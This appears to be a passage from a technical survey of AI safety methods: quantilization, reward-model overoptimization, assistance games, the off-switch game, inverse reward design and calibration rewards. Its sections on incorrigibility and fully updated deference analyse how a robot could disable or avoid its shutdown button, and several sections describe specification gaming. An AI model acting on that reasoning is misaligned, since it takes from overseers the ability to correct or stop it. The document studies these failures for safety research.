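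Taylor's quantilizer also avoids a problem with satisficing, a simpler method in which a system accepts any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues imagine telling a system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which easily meets that target. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose that plan if the reference policy almost never would.

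It is hard to find a suitable reference, because a random action from it has to be safe and a random action from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job. Taylor and colleagues regard this as the main problem with quantilizers, and it gets worse as the task gets harder. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, $q$ has to be about a billionth, and the bound then permits up to a billion times the ordinary level of harm.

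The guarantee also weakens when decisions repeat. Ten decisions by a 0.1-quantilizer can make one particular sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the reference. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions with an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, but it assumes that costs are independent, so it would not cover, for example, a series of messages that are individually harmless but together spell out a malicious program.

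The bound also doesn't apply if the reward leaves out large benefits as well as large harms. Suppose half of a trader's ordinary actions have a hidden harm of 100 and the other half a hidden benefit of 100. The trader does no net harm on average, but a 0.5-quantilizer might pick only from the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when the omitted part of the reward has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation of the reference has a guarantee.

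Carey also ran experiments in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the system trained to maximize that reward leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations did better than the maximizers on the true objective in all three tasks.

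A 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three with a theoretical guarantee. Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations (380 games of pinball), so they only approximated the policy in the proof.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimization is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts good plans along with bad ones. It describes limiting how far ahead a system plans as more promising.

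### Optimizing a learned reward too far

Experiments on language models show why some limit is necessary. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this happens. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

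The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $k$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas, one for each method of optimization:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = k\,(a - b\,k) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = k\,(a - b \log k)$$

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. By the formula, the gold score peaks at $k = a/2b$ and is back where it started at $k = a/b$, after four times as much divergence. The team chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, and it held. (The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

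Best-of-$n$ has a guarantee much like a quantilizer's. The chance that a particular answer appears among $n$ attempts is at most $n$ times its probability under the reference policy, so expected harm is at most $n$ times the reference policy's. The gold score can still fall within this bound, which at $n = 1{,}000$ allows a thousand times the reference policy's expected harm.

Larger proxy models and more training data delayed the decline, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made less difference than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

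When Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, it changed how far training went, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Stopping training earlier would have given the same benefit. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also warn against treating divergence as a universal measure of optimization. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-$n$ for a comparable change in score, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot.

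Later work found a similar pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. Correcting for answer length, one feature that models can exploit, did not solve the problem. Developers deciding how many more comparisons to buy would want to know how the amount of preference data affects the decline, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found a clear law for this.

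### Errors with heavy tails

Whether a KL penalty works depends partly on how often the reward model makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution.

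Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million answers. A policy that raises this rate to once in a hundred gains at least about 10 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that produces errors above a million needs only one in 100,000 answers for the same gain, and its divergence is below 0.0002. Ever larger errors can raise the average reward by any amount with almost no penalty, while nearly all the answers stay the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, because the learned reward becomes very high but the true value ends up no better than the reference policy's.

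If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty's weight falls towards zero. This requires the true value to be light-tailed too, and to have no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models. The scores mostly followed an approximate bell curve, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The team also searched for text that would get an extreme score from one of the models. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in reward, at a divergence of 13.35. Such a small gain for so much divergence suggests that these reward models don't have the fatal kind of error.

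This reassurance is limited. The larger of the two models had 7 billion parameters, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future rewards may have heavier tails because many real-world quantities, such as profit, do. They also think that real errors are probably not independent of true value, so the favourable theorem may not apply. However, many other kinds of policy also score well, and training may not find the catastrophic ones. Putting an upper bound on the reward would prevent this failure when training maximizes the average reward minus a KL penalty.

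Laidlaw and colleagues suggested measuring departure by comparing the states that two policies visit instead of the actions they choose, because a small change in a robot's steering can take the robot somewhere it has never been. Kwa and colleagues reply that KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy-tailed errors when it is used to compare states.

### When the reference is itself a guess

The trusted policy is usually a person's behaviour, and the reference is a model that predicts it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the difference between the behaviour and the model's prediction of it matters a great deal for advanced systems. They prove that when the reference is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, a KL limit no longer reliably controls a sufficiently capable agent.

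If a KL penalty uses a trusted person's true policy as its reference, the penalty is infinite for anything the person would never do. But a predictor trained on a limited amount of the person's behaviour can't rule such an act out. If it gives the act a probability of one in a thousand, an agent can do it for certain at a divergence of about 6.9 nats, which is a small penalty for a single act that brings in a lot of reward. The predictor's uncertainty will tend to be greatest in situations unlike those in its training data, where the designers most need the limit. A quantilizer with a learned reference has the same problem, because its bound is then based on the harm expected from the predicted policy rather than from the person's true policy.

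Cohen and colleagues accept that AI systems in 2024 were too weak to show exactly the failure in their proof, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", so that doubt about whether the trusted person would take an action counts against taking it. The proposal is theoretical, and an agent that followed it strictly might be able to do very little in an unfamiliar situation unless it had someone to ask.

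## Uncertainty about the goal as a reason to defer

An agent that holds back when in doubt needs someone to ask and a reason to ask. Designers can supply the reason by adding a humility term to the objective, but Stuart Russell proposes a different objective that makes asking useful without one. If an agent's task is to satisfy a person's preferences and it doesn't know what they are, whatever the person does is useful evidence of those preferences, including reaching for the off switch.

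### Russell's principles and the assistance game

Russell calls the usual approach, in which people write down an objective and build a machine to pursue it, the "standard model". His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles he wants to replace it with. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain about those preferences. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

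The second principle has little effect without the third. Russell notes that if a robot can never learn more about its objective, it can replace the possible objectives with their average and pursue that. This is no longer valid when the robot may get more evidence, because that evidence may be worth waiting for.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a game for a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The human knows a parameter $\theta$ that describes what she wants, while the robot has only a prior belief about it. At each step, both players see the state $s$, then the human chooses an action $a^H$ and the robot chooses an action $a^R$. Both aim to maximize the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, summed over time.

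This differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. If the robot adopted that function as its own, it might learn from watching her make coffee each morning to want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. The ordinary method also assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her. But she would teach the robot more by stopping to show it where she keeps the spare supplies than by making coffee as efficiently as she can.

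In one example, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52 and the human ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and that assumes she is ignoring it, then estimates $\theta$ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human teaches and the robot learns because this increases their shared reward, without a separate bonus for either.

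Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though it is still hard.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues model shutdown as a single decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know $U$, the action's value to the human. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

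Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. A human who knows the action's value and never errs allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

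The robot's reason to defer depends on the human's choice carrying information about $U$. If lightning might trip the switch at random, the robot gains nothing by leaving it exposed.

People also make mistakes. Let the human make the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.8\,(1-e)\times 10 \;-\; 0.2\,e \times 20 \;=\; 8 - 12e$$

which beats acting only while $e$ is below one third. If the robot gives the action a probability $p$ of being good, it prefers waiting to acting when

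$$20\,(1-p)(1-e) \;>\; 10\,p\,e$$

The left side is the expected harm that the human prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit that she blocks by mistake. At $p = 0.99$ and $e = 0.05$, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.495. The robot acts because acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4. If the human errs 5% of the time, the robot stops waiting once its confidence passes about 97.4%.

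Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H'(U)\big] - |\mu|\, \Pr(C)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative, and $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$. Its slope, $\pi_H'$, measures how closely her choices follow the value. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot is certain of $U$, the first term is zero, and the robot has no reason to wait for a human who might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a game in which the human first sends the robot a message about her preferences. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about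 those preferences.

Designers should sometimes want the robot to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch.

Designers might try to preserve deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how this would affect a robot that receives a noisy reading of a customer's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss in value grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

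### When the robot's model is wrong

If the robot in the example is right to be 99% confident, the human is better off when it acts. But if the true probability is still 80%, acting is worth 4, while waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time is worth 7.4. Because the robot has misjudged its own uncertainty, it ignores her when she would have helped most.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds a series of small games around such errors. ("Incorrigible" means resistant to correction, and CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) In one game, a machine chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine values the risky path at $2 + 52\theta$. It then takes that path whatever the human tells it, because it values the risky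 path at no less than 2 and the safe path at 1. In half of those cases the true result is −50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, and nothing the human does can make the total positive.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying it has no benefit. If programmers hard-code the machine to obey, the human can ask for the safe path and shut the machine down when it takes the other path. The game is then worth 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the place where the button works, it does, and the loss returns.

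Carey also tries rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have received leaves it roughly indifferent, so it will avoid the button for even a tiny gain.

These games are consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot reasons from a correct prior and a correct model of the reward. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when such assumptions have failed. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and thinks it could fit within an assistance game. The 10% error rate is invented, so the games show what an error can do, but not how common such errors are.

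Milli and others propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys at first and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Carey responds with the example of a robot whose model treats a better action and a worse one as the same action. The robot sees the human choose this action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then performs the worse version forever.

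The robot may also misjudge how the human communicates. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a literal human, who simply acts well, with a pedagogic one, who chooses actions that teach. It proves that a robot does worse if it wrongly assumes the human is pedagogic than if it wrongly assumes the human is literal. So a designer who doesn't know which kind of person will use the robot has some reason to assume the literal kind.

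That caution has a drawback. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of assistance games in which standard inference from behaviour can learn only so much about the goal, because several actions serve the task equally well and don't reveal it. If the human deliberately picks the most informative of these actions, and the robot interprets her choice on that assumption, one step resolves the uncertainty. They demonstrate this in a simple block-building task.

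### The problem of fully updated deference

The other main objection is that the robot may find a better way to learn than by letting people switch it off. In an essay on *updated deference*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagine an AI that is unsure which of several goals is correct and believes that people know. When people try to shut it down, it should infer that its current guess is wrong and that they will serve the true goal better without it. But the AI could instead stay on, learn the goal by observing people, and then pursue that goal itself.

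The off-switch example can include this option. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8. If the robot can disable the switch, study the human, and then judge the action with an error rate of only 2%, doing so is worth 7.76, so it disables the switch. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective, but they acknowledge that a robot with other sources may disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

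Losing the off switch matters mainly when the robot's rule for learning goals leads it to the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, and people know more about it than the AI does. Once they tell it "red", it no longer needs them. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

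The essay considers some ways to avoid this problem. Designers could make the AI believe that human behaviour reveals nothing more about the goal, but then it would have no reason to think that people would pursue the goal well on their own. They could make human behaviour compatible with every goal the AI still considers possible, but the AI could probably find something that serves all of those goals even better. Or they could give it uncertainty that no evidence can resolve, in which case it averages over the possibilities, as Russell agrees, and acts as if it had a fixed objective.

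Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to give a modern AI such a goal. Russell answers that this is a difficulty with deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people program explicitly. He also rejects the complaint that learning human values only moves the problem to the choice of a learning rule. He argues that finding the square root of a trillion-digit number in one's head is hopeless, but writing an algorithm for it and proving the algorithm correct is real progress.

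Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argues that this doesn't help with shutdown, because nobody would need to stop a machine built with a perfect rule, and a machine built with an imperfect one wouldn't let people stop it. Russell maintains that an AI that starts from a weak prior and gradually converges would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper.

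Much of this disagreement is about the prior. Russell's convergence argument is strong if the prior gives some weight to the true goal and human behaviour can distinguish that goal from the others. In his own summary of the theory, he attaches similar conditions to the claim that an assistance robot benefits people. If the prior leaves out the true goal, uncertainty still makes the robot defer as long as people remain its best source of information. That could be valuable for systems that are worse than people at judging the consequences of their actions, but it is a poor basis for controlling systems that are much better at it. Carey's separately verified module looks more useful for those systems.

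### Inverse reward design

People also give a robot evidence about their goal when they write its reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one, and only for the environment the designer had in mind. A designer who tests a robot on dirt and grass has probably chosen a reward that works on those surfaces, but her choice gives the robot no information about lava.

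The method represents each stretch of a route by a list of features, such as how much grass it crosses, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $w$. The robot first plans in the training environment using the stated reward, and records the average features of the resulting routes, $\tilde\phi$. It then scores each candidate for the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \text{stated reward}) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}$$

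The numerator is large if the stated reward leads to behaviour that scores highly under $w$. The denominator sums the same quantity over all the rewards the designer could have stated, so a candidate $w$ gains probability only if the reward she chose leads to better behaviour under $w$ than the alternatives would. The number $\beta$ represents how good the robot assumes she is at designing rewards.

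In a training environment without lava, the lava feature is always zero, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula. The robot learns a lot about grass, but if the prior treats the weights as independent, its belief about the lava weight correctly stays unchanged.

It must still act on that uncertainty. Suppose it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of candidate weights and choose the route $\xi$ that does best when each step $s_t$ gets its least favourable weights:

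$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

This robot assigns lava a value of −10 and goes around it. Because it uses its objective when planning, it can avoid a hazard that was absent from training.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In another, two sensors always agreed in training, but one of them mistook lava for the target in the test. In both versions, a robot using inverse reward design entered lava in a smaller share of runs than one that took the stated reward literally.

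A harder version gave the robot 50 raw measurements per cell and no feature for lava. When the designer's reward was a linear function of those measurements, the robot still avoided lava about as well as in the simpler versions. When the reward depended on a classifier that could output only dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, so the robot could not tell that the terrain was new when it planned its route.

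Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, much as side-effect penalties need a baseline. Adding a different constant to each candidate reward function can change which route has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which route is best on average. In a preliminary comparison, measuring rewards against the average features from training worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training maps.

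The robot also avoids unexpected things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, the same condition on which Russell and Yudkowsky disagree. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes one restriction by requiring only the stated reward to be linear. The true reward can take any form, as long as the robot has a prior over it and can approximately update that prior.

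### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case planning to an idealized agent with a mentor. The agent is uncertain between many world-models, each of which predicts its observations and rewards. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability passes a threshold $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ above). It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

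Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A bold plan is worth 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and a cautious plan is worth 0.5 in both. With $\beta = 0.5$ the agent considers only the first model and chooses the bold plan. With $\beta = 0.85$ it considers the first two and chooses the cautious plan.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent could stay ignorant forever. To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would get in that world. It asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor would get 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks with probability 0.2. It also asks whenever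 its own worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero, so deference fades here too. The agent still keeps one protection. For any event in a broad class chosen in advance, designers can set $\beta$ high enough that the probability of the agent ever causing that event for the first time is as small as they like, though not zero. These events can include disasters that nobody knows how to describe formally.

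The guarantee covers only unprecedented events, so it doesn't stop the agent from repeating a harm the mentor has already caused. It also blocks unprecedented benefits as strongly as unprecedented harms. It assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and in general the calculation is intractable. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will preserve the results, but they cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their performance results describe long-run behavior, and other researchers have bounded the regret in the meantime.

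### Assistance games with language models

Current training methods give language models little reason to stay uncertain about what a user wants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards single answers that people rate highly, which discourages clarifying questions. It proposes assistance games as an alternative but names two obstacles: planning under uncertainty about the reward is generally intractable, and the assistant needs a model of how people will respond to it. In the paper's Minecraft benchmark, an assistant that doesn't know the design of a house helps a person build it. PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, easily learned to build known houses but struggled to help when the design was unknown.

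Timing is also difficult. *MindZero* (2026) tests a helper that must guess which two blocks a person wants to join while the person is still moving. If it guesses too late, there is little left to help with, but a wrong guess means it works towards the wrong goal and has to change course, which can be worse than waiting.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to conversation. Hadfield-Menell, a member of the team, complains that AI systems "jump to conclusions about what you want and then follow through" (*Humility by Design*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, one of the team's funders). Earlier assistance games draw one fixed goal from a known list, but a shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and later add that it must contain no dairy. The new version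 therefore uses a changing set of goals written in ordinary language, and the reward is the number of active goals that the agent satisfies.

GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue) uses existing language models to infer goals from a conversation. After each exchange, one model proposes possible sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. In the more elaborate of two versions, a model then compares pairs of sets and picks the one that better fits the conversation. Each set has a tally of wins and a tally of losses, both starting at 1, and each comparison adds two points to the relevant tally. The agent treats a set as settled if its share of wins is at least 85% and the variance of that estimate is at most 2%. It uses the settled sets to choose an action, and the others may prompt further questions.

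Under these rules, three wins in a row settle a set, but if there is one loss, settling it takes eight wins. The variance shrinks as the model makes more comparisons, even if the user has said nothing new. The numbers therefore measure how consistently the model prefers one reading of the conversation, which may differ from the probability that the reading is right.

Ma and colleagues first tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was certain to be among the candidates, pairwise comparison found it every time, while simpler prompts found it 56% to 63% of the time. When the models had to generate the candidates themselves, pairwise comparison scored 33%, no better than the alternatives. GOOD chooses well between goals that somebody has already thought of, but the lava problem is hard because nobody has thought of the right goal.

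Ma and colleagues then tested GOOD on whole conversations about grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat agents that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per round. But they tried seven configurations of GOOD and only one of each baseline, which gave GOOD more chances to come out ahead. GOOD also scored far higher for interpretability, which they say they expected because the baselines don't display any goals for a judge to check.

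One language model simulated the users from written descriptions, and another graded the results. In a small check, human ratings correlated with the grading model's at 0.99 for some shopping tasks and 0.85 for some robot tasks. The "people" described in the Schmidt Sciences profile as refining their preferences mid-conversation were these simulated users.

GOOD also doesn't change how the underlying models are trained. Its agents ask questions because the surrounding program prompts them to, so the experiments don't test the off-switch argument, which concerns agents that defer because their own objective gives them a reason to. Ma and colleagues claim neither optimality nor convergence.

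## Rewards for stated confidence and for abstaining

Designers can also build humility into a language model's reward, so that admitting doubt does not depend on a surrounding program. Some rewards give credit for abstaining, which means replying "I don't know" instead of giving an answer that is probably wrong. With others, the model states the probability that its answer is right, and that probability is scored once the answer has been marked. Both kinds are meant to make the model calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

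### Why models guess

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but one person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text is a good estimate of how often the model will need a fact it has never seen. In an idealized setting with arbitrary facts like these, they prove that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly this share. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least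 about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof assumes that the model imitates its training text well. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would imitate human writing poorly. OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.

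Later training could teach them to do so, but the usual reward discourages it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A model with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess even when $p$ is 1%. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined use this all-or-nothing grading. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who want to do well on these benchmarks have little reason to train a model that abstains.

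### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and scoring answers as follows:

$$\text{right: } 1 \qquad \text{abstain: } 0 \qquad \text{wrong: } -\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, which does not match its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ from answering, so it should abstain. At $t = 0.9$ a wrong answer costs 9 points, and at $t = 0$ it costs nothing, as in ordinary grading.

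Some school examinations have long used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, because otherwise the ranking of models depends on the size of a hidden penalty, with heavier penalties favoring models that abstain more often. They would also rather change the leading benchmarks than add new hallucination tests, because a model that abstains would still be at a disadvantage on all the other benchmarks. *Nature* published a version of their argument in 2026.

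Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried the obvious way to train a model on this rule. They put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and rewarded the model accordingly. This failed with a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The threshold had little effect on how often the model refused, and the model refused too often at $t = 0$, where refusing never increases the reward. They attribute the failure to the noisy training signal that random thresholds create.

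### Proper scoring rules

They had more success when the model stated its confidence. Rewarding stated confidence requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated confidence $q$ and the actual result into a score. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability.

Some natural scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between $q$ and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.42 when $q$ is 0.7, but only 0.3 when $q$ is 1. Squaring the distance makes 0.7 the value of $q$ with the lowest expected penalty. The squared distance is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950.

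Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. For a model whose chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

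$$p\,(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. At $p = 0.7$, the expected reward is 0.49 for an honest model and 0.40 for one that claims certainty. An honest model's expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

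However, the reward gives a model little reason to improve on questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Raising its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to an honest model's expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under the ordinary reward, both improvements add 0.1.

The threshold rule leads to the same formula. Suppose a model states its confidence $q$, and a simple program then abstains on its behalf whenever $q$ is below the user's threshold $t$. Wu and colleagues rescale the scores so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns $-1$ and abstaining earns $2t - 1$, which does not change the best choice at any threshold. They then average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a right answer, the average is

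$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt \;=\; q + (q - q^2) \;=\; 2q - q^2$$

and for a wrong answer it is $-q + (q - q^2) = -q^2$. These are exactly the RLCR rewards. A model that learns from them doesn't need to know the threshold in advance, because the user can choose it afterwards.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which appear among several irrelevant ones. The team removed one of the two relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often lacked information it needed.

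They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence. For each group they took the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error |
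|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration errors in the second row almost exactly match the model's shares of wrong answers, 37% and 46%, because its stated confidence was almost always close to 100%. On one dataset of commonsense questions, this high confidence looked like good calibration because every method was right about 90% of the time.

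Giving half credit for abstaining is equivalent to the threshold rule at $t = 0.5$, so it teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half. Damani and colleagues also point out that a model that learns to skip hard questions may stop practising them. Their comparison is somewhat unfair to this method, though, because they measured its calibration with a prompt that told the model never to abstain.

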